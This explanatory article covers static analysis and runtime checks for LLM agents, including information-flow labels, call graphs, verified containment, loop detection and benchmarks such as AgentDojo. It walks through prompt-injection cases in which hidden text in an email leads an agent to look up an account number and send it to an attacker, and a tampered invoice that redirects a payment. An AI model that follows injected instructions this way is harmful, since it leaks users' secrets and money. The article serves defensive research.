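# What static code analysis can guarantee about agents whose next action a language model chooses

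## How an agent runs and what program analysis needs to know

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose its next action, then carries out that action. The action is usually a tool call, which is a request to run a named function, such as one that sends an email, with arguments the model has filled in. Static analysis works out what a program can do without running it. Compilers use it to reject code that adds a number to a piece of text, and security teams use it to find ways a password might leak. Unlike testing, it can establish facts about every possible run of a program, which makes it attractive for software that handles people's mail and money.

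A static analyser reads a program's code to find out which function runs after which. An agent's code does not contain that information, because the model's output determines the order while the program runs. How much the analyser can still guarantee depends on where the model's output enters the program.

### The agent loop

Stripped of error handling, almost every agent has the same core:

```
1  history = [system_message, user_request]
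2  repeat:
3      reply = model(history, tools); if it is plain text, return it
4      name, args = parse(reply)
5      result = tools[name](args)
6      history = history + [reply, result]
```

Line 3 sends the model the whole conversation so far, with a description of each tool and its parameters. Whether the model is calling a tool or giving a final answer, it produces a string of tokens, and the program tells the two apart by the string's format, usually a small JSON record. Line 4 extracts the tool's name and arguments, line 5 runs the tool, and line 6 adds the outcome to the conversation. Then the loop repeats. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the popularity of this design to ReAct and Toolformer, two early systems that had language models call tools.

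Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also give the loop a compact mathematical form. They treat the model as a function from messages and tool descriptions to either a tool call or a final text. A tool is a function of another kind:

tool : state of the world × arguments → new state of the world × result

The model's function does not include the state of the world. A model can request that an email be sent, but only line 5 sends it, and the application that contains the loop can refuse. Bad actions can therefore be blocked between lines 4 and 5. Line 6 creates a risk because it adds whatever a tool returns to the same history as the user's own request.

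### A supplier's email

Suppose an employee asks her agent to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to her manager. The agent has three tools. `read_email` fetches a message from her inbox, `lookup_account` returns an account number from the company's confidential records, and `send_email` sends text to any address.

In an ordinary run, the loop executes three times and never runs `lookup_account`. On the first pass, the model requests `read_email`. On the second, with the message now in the history, the model writes a summary and requests `send_email` with the manager's address. On the third, it replies in plain text that the job is done.

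Suppose the email also contains a sentence, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling the reader to look up the account number first and send it to an address the attacker controls. The sentence enters the history at line 6, and the model receives it with the rest of the history on the next pass. If the model follows the instruction, it requests `lookup_account`, then `send_email` to the attacker, then `send_email` to the manager with a good summary, while every line of the loop works as its programmer intended.

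This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. Costa and colleagues open with a similar example, in which a malicious message hijacks a request to summarise a project's emails for a manager. They assume that the user's request, the system message and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. They also assume that the attacker cannot watch the exchange between program and model, but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, for instance by receiving an email. They note that a model can also misinterpret a request and make an equally harmful call with no attacker involved.

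The weakness comes from how models process text. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, explains that a model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, and that no reliable mechanism enforces a privilege boundary between the system prompt, the user's query and a document the agent has retrieved.

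Training has made some models far harder to fool. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an attacker has a 1.0% chance of succeeding within fifteen attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 24% to 53% for most other developers' models. But a stronger attacking program, which Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, succeeded against Claude Opus 5 at least once in all 40 coding scenarios. It had 200 attempts at each, and Anthropic's extra safeguards were on. Anthropic considers that test much more permissive than real conditions, and it probably is. However, Anthropic also notes in the system card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. So even if the success rate is low, there is good reason to want a guarantee that does not depend on the model resisting attacks.

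### What an analyser works out from an ordinary program

In conventional software, such guarantees come from the program's text. Here is a short program with no model in it:

```
1  def notify(supplier, verbose):
2      account = lookup_account(supplier)
3      text = "Invoice received from " + supplier
4      if verbose:
5          text = text + ", account " + account
6      send_email("all-staff@firm.example", text)
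7
8  notify("Acme", verbose=False)
```

The company wants to know whether an account number can ever reach the all-staff mailing list. Running the program with `verbose` off would leak nothing, but it wouldn't show what happens with `verbose` on. A static analyser covers both cases by examining the program's text.

The analyser needs a call graph, a map of which functions may call which others. In this program the last line calls `notify`, and `notify` calls `lookup_account` and `send_email`. The map is easy to draw because the programmer wrote each function's name where it is called. The analyser combines the map with the order of the lines within each function to get the program's control flow, the order in which its operations run.

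A person also has to give the analyser a list of sources and a list of sinks, because it cannot derive them from the code. A source is a point where sensitive or untrusted data enters the program, such as line 2. A sink is an operation that such data must not reach unchecked, such as line 6. For example, nothing in the text of `lookup_account` indicates that account numbers are confidential while supplier names are not.

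The analyser can then use the map and lists for taint tracking, in which it marks the data from the source and follows the mark to see whether it reaches the sink. The variable `account` gets the mark at line 2. Line 3 builds `text` from unmarked parts. Line 5 adds the account number, so `text` now carries the mark too. By line 6 the two branches have merged, and `text` carries the mark only if `verbose` was true. Without the value of `verbose`, the analyser has to allow for both cases, so it reports a possible leak.

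The report is a false alarm, because the only call to `notify` passes `False`, so line 5 never runs. A more precise analyser would follow the call graph back to line 8, find that no other value is ever passed, and drop the report. But this is reliable only if the call graph is complete. If another file calls `notify` with `verbose=True` and the call graph lacks that call, the analyser will wrongly drop a true report.

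Specialists call an analysis sound if it misses no violation of the property it checks. An analyser that reports a leak in every program is sound but useless, so the difficulty is to be sound with few false alarms. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether that program ever shows a given kind of behaviour. An analyser that always returns an answer must therefore sometimes be wrong, and its designer chooses whether it raises false alarms or misses violations. Designers of tools for aircraft software tend to accept false alarms, while designers of everyday bug-finders often accept missed violations because programmers soon stop reading a tool's reports if too many are false.

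A run-time check, which tests the values a program has while it runs, avoids part of this dilemma. Suppose the program carries the mark along with the data and tests for it just before line 6. With `verbose` off, the text has no mark and the email goes out. With `verbose` on, the program stops. This removes the false alarm, because the check tests the actual text. However, tracking the mark adds work to every run, and a refusal comes while a user is waiting for her email, long after the programmer could have fixed the fault. The result also applies only to the run being checked. And the check covers only the contents of the email, although some formal definitions of security also count what an outsider can infer from the fact that an email arrived at all.

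Unlike this program, the agent loop calls a function whose name is a variable, and the variable's value comes from the model (line 5, `tools[name](args)`). A sound call graph therefore needs an arrow from that line to every tool the agent has.

### Labels and how they combine

One kind of mark was enough for the mailing list, where the only worry was a secret getting out. The supplier's email raises two worries at once. The account number should not leave the company, and a stranger's words should not determine where the agent sends things. To keep the two apart, analysts attach to each value a label, a mark that records who may read the value (its confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (its integrity). In the simplest scheme each half of the label has two settings, public or secret and trusted or untrusted, which gives four combinations:

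```
               untrusted, secret
              /                 \
   untrusted, public       trusted, secret
              \                 /
               trusted, public
```

Data may only move up this diagram. A program may treat a public value as secret, since that only adds restrictions, but treating a secret value as public would leak it. Trusted is below untrusted for the same reason. Treating a trusted value as untrusted does no harm, but relying on an untrusted value might. The two middle points are unordered because turning either into the other would remove a restriction.

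Mathematicians call such an arrangement a lattice. For present purposes its useful feature is that any two points have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest point that lies at or above both. Joins settle what label to give a value with mixed ancestry. The supplier wrote the email, so its text is untrusted, and for simplicity let it be public. The account number comes from the company's own records, so it is trusted and secret. If the model composes a message after reading both, the label of the message is

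(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

The message is secret because it may contain the account number, and untrusted because the supplier's words may have shaped it. Neither of its sources was both secret and untrusted, and combining the message with other data can never remove either restriction.

Costa and colleagues describe finer labels than the two-setting ones. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a value, and the join then keeps only those who appear on both lists. If the employee, her manager and the finance director may read the account number, and the employee, her manager and the supplier may read the email, then only the employee and her manager may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written a value. The join then merges the lists, because anyone who contributed to a part has contributed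 to the whole. A label can also cover a single field of a tool's result, so an email's arrival time, which the company's own mail server stamps, stays trusted while the body of the email is untrusted.

In the supplier example, the conversation starts at the bottom of the diagram, with a trusted and public request. It becomes untrusted after `read_email`, and secret as well after `lookup_account`. Costa and colleagues' basic design gives the model's reply the join of the labels of everything the model has just read, which they describe as sound but possibly too conservative. The model's request to email the attacker is therefore labelled untrusted and secret, the top of the diagram, and a rule that forbids `send_email` on untrusted advice blocks it.

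The same rule also blocks the summary for the manager when there is no attack. The model wrote that request, too, after reading the supplier's email, so its label is just as untrusted. This is the same kind of false alarm as in the mailing-list program, but here it blocks the one thing the user wanted done. Much of the research on securing agents is about how to allow the summary while still blocking the leak.

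### An invoice with one number changed

In a harder version of the story, the agent has a fourth tool, `send_payment`, and the employee asks it to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email. The attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and changed the payee's account number on an otherwise genuine invoice. The email contains no instructions to the agent, hidden or visible. The model requests `read_email`, then `send_payment` with the amount and account number on the invoice, and the money goes to the attacker.

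In the original story, the attack added steps. The agent ran `lookup_account`, which the task didn't need, and sent an email to an address nobody had mentioned. Anyone who had written down the proper sequence of tool calls beforehand would have spotted the difference. With the altered invoice, the sequence is right and a single value is wrong. The email contains no smuggled commands for a filter to find. Even a model immune to prompt injection would pay, as would many human clerks, who faced this kind of fraud before agents existed.

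Labels separate the safe values from the doubtful one, but only coarsely. The account number came from the email and is therefore untrusted, so a rule that money may go only to trusted account numbers blocks the transfer. The rule also blocks every honest invoice, because honest account numbers also arrive by email and get the same label. Before the company can pay anybody, someone or something has to endorse the number, which means deliberately treating an untrusted value as trusted. The grounds for endorsing it have to come from outside the email, such as a match with the supplier's details in the company's own records or a phone call to a number the employee already had.

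### What AgentDojo measures

A defence may stop attacks by blocking honest summaries and invoices too, so comparing defences requires counting the legitimate tasks each one blocks. Many researchers use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of agent tasks with and without prompt injections. It has four simulated workplaces, each with its own data and tools, and two kinds of task. A user task is something a legitimate user might want, such as finding out how many appointments she has today. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as stealing a security code from her inbox. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

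| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For every pair, the benchmark puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, in the body of an email or on a web page, and runs the agent. Ordinary code then inspects the final state of the simulated world to decide whether each side achieved its goal. For the user's task, the code also checks the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge.

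Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. These three figures need to be read together, because an agent that refuses every tool call stops every attack but is as useless as an analyser that reports a leak in every program.

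In 2024 the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks when not under attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a separate injection detector lowered that to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions. The models tested are now long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 900 combinations of task and attack.

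An attack success rate is the fraction of attempted attacks that succeeded, so a rate of zero is encouraging but doesn't prove that no attack can work. Debenedetti and colleagues made the AgentDojo benchmark extensible partly because it is easy to build a fragile defence that defeats any fixed list of attacks. The benchmark also leaves out attacks like the altered invoice. One of its banking tasks asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but AgentDojo expresses its attackers' goals as instructions to the agent, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. An agent whose defence does very well in the banking suite could therefore still pay the altered invoice.

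*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models that vet an agent's tool calls, also tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark by Li and colleagues (2026). AgentDyn's workflows are longer, and the agent has to revise its plans as it goes. Some of the third-party text contains instructions that help with the user's task, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds in data will fail at some of the work.

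## What is lost when a model chooses the next call, and what remains

A sound call graph of the agent loop has an arrow from `tools[name](args)` to every tool. One could take this further and argue that static analysis can establish nothing useful about agents.

A sound analysis has to include every call that could come next. The next call depends on the model's reply, which depends on the user's request and on emails and web pages the agent has yet to fetch. Most of that text doesn't exist when the analyser runs, so the analyser can't rule out any tool name in the reply, and any registered tool (any tool in the loop's `tools` table) may follow any other. Data can also flow from any tool to any later one, because the model has read every earlier result when it writes the next call's arguments. If a mark on data survives passing through the model, which is a separate question, then data from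 every source can reach every sink. When asked whether account numbers can leave the company, the analyser reports a possible leak for the supplier agent and for every other agent that can read private data and send data out, which includes most useful agents.

If the employee's agent has twelve tools and makes five calls, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 possible sequences. In 14,576 of them, about 6%, `lookup_account` comes somewhere before `send_email`, and a sound analyser will report a leak if even one of these is possible. Analysers can handle this many sequences, just as they handle the infinitely many paths of ordinary programs with loops, by working on the call graph. A call graph is useful for its missing arrows, since each one shows something the program cannot do. With twelve tools there are 144 possible arrows, and this graph has all of them because the model can choose any tool after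 any call, so the graph rules out no sequence.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, accept much of this. They expect techniques that model data flow from source code to fail on agents, and they consider testing a running agent the most viable approach. They still build a call graph to decide what to test. Their program compares the type of each tool's result with the types of the other tools' parameters, discards incompatible pairs, and asks a language model which of the rest make sense. Their four test agents had 107 tools between them, so complete graphs would have had about 3,000 arrows. The method found 301 of the 321 real connections and added 11 false ones.

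That is a large reduction, but the 20 missed connections mean that the graph is no longer sound. A connection also counts as "real" here only if one tool's output is a sensible input for the next. An attacker who writes instructions into an email could tell the model to pass one tool's output to another even when it isn't a sensible input.

Lin and colleagues then used the graph to list 608 routes from a source to a sink, wrote five requests for each route, and ran the agents. On 347 of the routes (57%), the agent sent out data that the user had not asked it to send and that a panel of three models classified as unnecessary for the task. The blanket alarm, though crude, would therefore have been right on most of these routes.

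### Reflection and eval

Program analysts faced this problem long before agents existed. Many languages support reflection, which lets a program look up a class or function by a name held in a string. Some also have `eval`, which runs a string as source code. In both cases, what runs depends on text that may not exist at analysis time. The agent loop's `tools[name](args)` is a mild form of reflection, while a tool for running shell commands or Python is much closer to `eval`.

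The usual response has been to ignore the problem. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that did not make deliberately unsound choices. For example, a practical analyser may assume that `eval` does nothing unless the analyser can work out the string in advance. The sound alternative is to assume that the string could do anything, which usually destroys precision, and often speed, because the analyser ends up computing enormous sets of possibilities. Livshits and colleagues proposed the word "soundy" for an analyser that treats most of a language soundly and leaves out a few features that experts know about. They accepted these omissions but wanted researchers to state them plainly.

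For Java reflection, the standard method is to search the program for the string that names the class or method. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection*, a 2017 paper, notes that this fails in the many cases where the string is unknown. It can also fail where a human reader would find the string at once. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, give a program that stores the word "Target" in a variable and uses that variable to look up the class on the next line. OPAL, a widely used analyser, resolves only literal strings at that point, so it drops the call without warning. Rafieian and colleagues compared the call graphs from three analysers with the calls that test programs made when they ran. They found 1,459 missing calls (659 for Soot, 541 for OPAL and 259 for WALA), and reflection was one of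 several causes.

Ignoring `eval` is no safer. In *The Eval that Men Do*, Richards, Hammer and colleagues recorded 550,358 calls to it on more than 10,000 websites in March 2011, and 82 of the 100 most popular sites used it. Many of the calls were unnecessary. One of their examples builds the text `Resource.message_error` partly from user input and evaluates it as code, so the string could contain any program. If the programmer had used the input as a key into the table of messages instead, it could only have selected an entry. *Eval begone!* describes a tool that helps programmers make such replacements, which is feasible because most calls to `eval` follow a few predictable patterns.

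An analysis of an agent cannot assume that the dynamic call does nothing, because the agent's call graph would then contain no tool calls. The strings are also more dangerous, since a stranger's email may have shaped the name of the agent's next tool, whereas a class name in a Java program usually comes from a programmer or a configuration file. But the agent is easier to analyze in one respect. A sound treatment of Java reflection may have to consider every class within reach, while the agent has twelve tools in a table that its developer wrote, and including them all takes almost no extra work. The only problem is that the result is uninformative, and the developer can change that as the web programmers did, by replacing an open choice with a narrower one.

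### Narrowing the choice in advance

Each premise of the argument describes a design choice that a developer can change. If the model commits to a complete program of calls before reading any emails, the text that decides those calls need not come from emails. A route from every source to every sink matters less if a check before each sink tests the data about to leave. Any tool can follow any other only if the program offers the model every tool at every step.

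In the supplier task, the program could offer only `read_email` on the first pass and only `send_email` on the second, then stop. No wording in the email can cause a call to `lookup_account`, because the program never offers that tool. The attacker might still receive the summary, because the model fills in the address.

Several popular frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, let developers write such restrictions as a workflow graph. Its nodes are steps (a model call, a tool, a person's approval) and its edges are the permitted transitions. This gives an analyser a control-flow graph that omits the forbidden transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph automatically from four frameworks and runs six checks on it. Three concern termination: whether the start leads to every exit, whether every reachable step can reach an exit, and whether any step is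 a dead end. The others test whether branching steps have conditional edges, whether tool steps name their tools, and whether the graph includes a human approval step.

A stricter version of the approval check is more interesting for security. The developer lists the sensitive tools, and the program deletes every human step from the graph and searches again from the graph's start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, the program prints the path that bypasses approval. If not, every path to that tool passes through a human step, whichever branches the model chooses.

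Xavier and colleagues also check rules about order, such as that a human review must follow each drafted email. They turn the rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. Its states are idle, waiting for a review, and violated. The analyser then searches all reachable pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. A graph with twelve steps has at most 36 such pairs, even if its loops allow infinitely many paths. If no reachable pair contains "violated", no path through the graph leads the automaton to that state.

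Such a proof covers only what the automaton encodes. As the paper defines this rule, the automaton enters "violated" when a second draft comes before a review of the first. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it unreviewed and stops would therefore pass. The stricter approval check would catch it, provided somebody had listed the sending tool as sensitive.

Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and included typical mistakes, so the results show what the tool can detect, not how common the faults are. Ten workflows had no human step, and five had structural defects. In an email-sorting workflow, for example, the step that drafts ordinary replies had no edge to the step that sends them, so those replies would silently never go out. The structural checks took only about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

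The guarantee also assumes that the extracted graph matches what the framework will run. The extractor made no errors on steps and edges in 27 small test cases, but in LangGraph it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It therefore treats an approval step with another name as a model call, and presumably treats a step named `human_review` as a person whether or not it asks anyone. Some frameworks can alter the graph during a run, after which the proof no longer applies unless the analyser checks the new graph. A graph also helps only as far as the developer has divided the work into separate steps. If one step is an ordinary agent with twelve tools, all 144 arrows between those tools are still possible within that step.

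### Proofs that hold for any reply

Some facts about an agent need no restriction on the model. Here is the loop again, with a limit on its passes and a check before each tool call:

```
1  history = [system_message, user_request]; steps = 0
2  while steps < 20:
3      steps = steps + 1
4      reply = model(history, tools); if it is plain text, return it
5      name, args = parse(reply)
6      if name in tools and allowed(name, args, history):
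7          result = tools[name](args)
8      else: result = "refused"
9      history = history + [reply, result]
```

An analyser can establish from this code that the loop makes at most 20 passes, that line 7 runs only tools in the table, and that every call on line 7 has first passed `allowed`, a runtime monitor (trusted code that allows or denies each tool call). These proofs hold for any reply because they don't depend on its contents. To prove that every tool call in the whole application passes `allowed`, the analyser must also confirm that no other code calls the tools directly. Programmers wrote that code, so ordinary call-graph analysis applies, though as usual it can miss calls made through reflection.

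In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this reasoning into computer-checked proofs. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a procedure with no body. The proofs can rely only on the type of the procedure's result, which is an action from a fixed list of kinds. A proof about the surrounding program therefore has to cover every value of that type, whether the model is careless, hijacked or malicious.

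Proving this does not require going through 248,832 sequences, or any sequences at all. Write s for the program's state, a for the action the model requests, e for the resulting effect on the outside world (possibly none, if the program refuses) and s′ for the next state. Let Π(s, a, e, s′) be the policy, a statement that is true of permitted steps. The verifier needs a condition Inv on states for which two things hold:

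Inv(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state

For every action a, if Inv(s) holds and the program can go from s to s′ with effect e, then Inv(s′) and Π(s, a, e, s′) also hold

By induction, every step of every run then obeys the policy. In the limited loop above, Inv could be the condition that `steps` lies between 0 and 20. Moon and Varshney first prove the result for a simple abstract machine. They then prove that each step of a more detailed model of the framework corresponds to a step of the abstract machine with the same action, so the detailed model is also safe.

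They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework with four kinds of action. The verified program reads files only inside a designated workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny compiles it to executable Python. Checking each path took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. Proofs like this used to take experts months, but here language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked them.

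This policy would not stop the attack in the supplier story, because `read_email`, `lookup_account` and `send_email` are all on the approved list. But a policy may also refer to a call's arguments and to the program's state. It could, for example, allow email only to addresses inside the company, or forbid sending anything after `lookup_account` has run. Either rule would stop the leak, with a proof that no reply from the model can get around it. A policy cannot require the summary to be accurate, because accuracy depends on what the text means. It can partly protect against the altered invoice, since the program can enforce a ceiling on payments or a list of approved accounts, but it cannot check whether an account number is genuine.

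The proofs in *Lean4Agent* (2026) lack this independence from the model. They verify that each step of a workflow gets what it needs from earlier steps, assuming that a model step can achieve its stated result when its preconditions hold. This helps find gaps in a design but offers little protection against prompt injection, because a successful injection makes the assumption false.

Moon and Varshney's proof also has assumptions, but they concern ordinary software. The largest is that every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the verified program. The proof doesn't cover a library that opens its own network connection, or faults in Python or the operating system. What the approved tools can do matters just as much. If one of them runs arbitrary shell commands, which is the extreme case of the `eval` problem, the theorem remains true but guarantees almost nothing.

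A proof can also be correct but establish the wrong property. Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the step that wrote the safety properties, so that the models wouldn't write specifications that just restated the code. For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible. One of their two test agents retrieved documents in a way that the standard template of properties had no field for. In the run with visible code, the model left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field was true only because it applied to nothing. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks. A person still has to read the policy and check whether it covers what the agent does.

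### Loops without a limit

Frameworks offer the limit on line 2 as a setting, under names such as `max_turns` and `max_iterations`, but developers still leave it out, switch it off or attach it to the wrong loop. The agent can then call the model and its tools over and over, at the owner's expense.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a static analyser, IAL-Scan, to find such loops in Python projects that use any of eight frameworks. It first translates the source into a common set of facts about which code calls a model or tool, what controls repetition, which data grows, and where the limits are. It needs this step because many agent loops don't look like loops in the source. In LangGraph, two calls to `add_edge` can create one. The analyser then builds a graph and looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. It keeps a group if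 the repetition can reach a costly operation or add to stored data, and if no effective limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on an inner agent's turns does not count as a limit on an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

An exit that depends on the model does not count as a bound either. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, a `while True` loop calls the model and ends when the reply contains usable text or a tool call. If the reply is empty, the program adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again, with a slightly longer history each time. The model will nearly always answer properly on the next attempt, but nothing in the code guarantees it. IAL-Scan treats the loop as unbounded for the same reason that Dafny must consider every possible action.

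The static stage produced 340 candidates across 6,549 public repositories. GPT-5.5 filtered these to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. All 68 lacked a firm limit. The most common patterns were retries after an error, repeated tool calls, and conversations between agents with no cap on turns.

Those are good results for a bug-finder, but they don't guarantee that the other repositories are free of such loops. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 264 projects concerned, the static stage gave the same 340 candidates each time, but the model's filtering varied. Two further runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults. Without the filter, a reviewer would keep all 68 but face 272 false alarms. Among the extra reports from two rival methods based on language models, Hou and colleagues also found seven genuine faults that IAL-Scan had missed. For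 a developer who controls the loop, adding a counter and proving that it works is much easier than searching for a missing one.

### What the tools themselves do

So far, we have treated a tool as just a name in a table. But an approved list that contains `write_file` is reassuring only if `write_file` does nothing except write files. Many agents now use tools from third-party servers, and the model chooses them using plain-English descriptions that may be out of date or wrong. Unlike the model's next reply, a tool's code exists before the agent runs, so an analyser can read it.

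*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype analyser that follows data through a tool's code until it reaches library functions that touch the outside world, then writes a summary of the effects. One test used a real `write_file` tool with added code that sends the length of each file over the network. The summary showed that the path and the content affect a file write, and that the content also affects a network write, which the tool's description did not mention. A policy that forbids network traffic during work on confidential code can therefore reject the tool before it runs.

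File paths are harder to check because the model supplies them during the run. A user may want to allow writes only inside her project folder, but the analyser has to assume that the path could be any on the machine, so a policy based on the summary alone must reject the tool. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which tests the actual path during the run against a policy that arrives with the call. The developer might forget a sandbox or tamper with the policy before it gets there, but the analyser can check the code for both. It guarantees that the test always happens by rejecting any tool with an unwrapped operation that the policy does not explicitly allow, or with an instruction that might change the sandbox's settings.

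Adam and colleagues compared four set-ups on three recorded coding sessions, each in a version that did what the user intended and a version that went wrong:

| Protection | Intended sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

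Six hand-picked cases illustrate a design but are weak evidence of how often it would work. The experiment also assumed a correct policy for every call, including whether a file contained a secret key. Writing such policies may well be harder than enforcing them. The client also needs proof that the remote server is running the analysed code, and Adam and colleagues propose using security hardware to provide it.

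The prototype handles tools written in Rust, whose strict type system makes effects comparatively easy to trace. Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript, where reflection and `eval` make effects harder to trace, so a sound analyser would reject more harmless tools. Shell commands, databases and web services lie outside the tool's own code in any language. For a tool that passes the model's text to a shell, the analyser can prove that the command runs in a sandbox, but the sandbox has to limit what the command can do.

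## Whether taint survives a model call

A taint tracker seldom analyzes all the code that a program runs. When it reaches a call into a large library, it usually uses a dataflow summary, which lists the inputs that can affect the function's output. For a function that joins two pieces of text, the output gets the taint labels of both. A wrong summary can hide a leak, but there are ways to detect such errors for ordinary code. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, had a language model write summaries for methods in six large Go codebases. They worked out which flows each summary ruled out, then used lightweight static analysis to try to prove that the method's code had no such flows. They proved the summaries sound for 93% of the methods.

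Nobody can check a summary of a model call in this way. The code that runs a model does much the same arithmetic for every prompt. How a supplier's email affects the output depends on billions of learned numbers and on the rest of the prompt. The analyser therefore needs another rule for deciding whether to treat the model's output as tainted.

### Three rules for one email

Suppose the company allows `send_email` only if the address is trusted. After reading the supplier's email, the employee's agent requests a `send_email` call with two arguments, her manager's address and a summary.

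The program could give all of the model's output the combined labels of its inputs, as in Costa and colleagues' basic design. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across many queries, does this for a model that reads untrusted data and has no tools. It also adds the labels of whatever determined that the model would be called. As before, this stops the leak but also blocks the honest summary. Specialists call this needless spread of restrictions label creep.

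The program could instead mark nothing in the model's reply as tainted. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established code analysers, treat the reply as opaque and so miss every data flow that passes through the model. Under this rule, the summary goes out with the account number in it.

A third possibility is to estimate which inputs affected the model's output. The call with the manager's address could then go ahead, because the address came from the employee's request and only the summary came from the email. The call with the attacker's address would be blocked, because that address came from the email. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) takes this approach, passing a mark from one piece of data to another when the first causally contributes to the second, and giving each mark a confidence score between 0 and 1.

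An estimate could also help with secrets. Suppose the employee looked up an account number earlier in the conversation and now wants to thank the supplier for the invoice. If the program marks everything as secret, the thank-you note can't leave the company, even though it doesn't contain the account number. How much estimating helps depends on how often models leave an input unused.

### What models did with 8,119 inputs

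Xu, Cheng and colleagues collected evidence on this from open-source Python programs. They write a model call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is a prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values that the program puts into its gaps (the placeholders), M is the model and o is its output. They want to know which of the values show up in o.

The data came from PromptSet, a public collection of programs that call language models. An agent read each source file, found the model calls, and generated a plausible value for every placeholder from the surrounding code. It then ran each completed prompt and stored the output. This produced 8,119 placeholder-output pairs.

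To describe the pairs, Xu and colleagues devised 25 labels along two dimensions. One is how much of the input survives:

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | "GDP of France" appears in the answer |
| 3 | The meaning, in other words | A request to fix a login bug becomes one to resolve an authentication issue |
| 2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
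| 1 | A decision, score or category | A product review becomes the number 4 |
| 0 | Nothing visible | An instruction to be a helpful assistant leaves no trace |

The other dimension is the form of the output, which can be prose, structured data such as JSON, or something a computer can execute. Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from theory, then added ten after reading 200 random pairs. A second round of reading produced no new labels.

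Three language models from different companies labelled every pair independently. Each then received the others' labels and reasons, and could revise its own labels in up to three rounds. A label was final if at least two models agreed on it. Their agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled.

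The method treats an input as unused only if all its labels are among these four: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. This was true of 7% of the pairs. In a later sample of programs, described below, the figure was 12% to 14%. Marking every input as used is therefore wrong for roughly one input in ten.

The researchers then tested whether the labels improve taint tracking. Three reviewers examined 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as running a database query, in 62 files. They judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could influence what reached the operation. Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, recall is the share of real flows that the method reports, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

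| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model about the whole route (best of four models) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Discard unused inputs, then have a model trace the output through the code (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The labels cannot explain the higher recall, because the method uses them only to discard inputs, and discarding an input never finds a flow. The gain more likely comes from the method's assumption that all the other inputs reach the output, so the model only has to follow the output through ordinary code. The most accurate method in this test therefore treats most inputs the same way as a method that marks everything.

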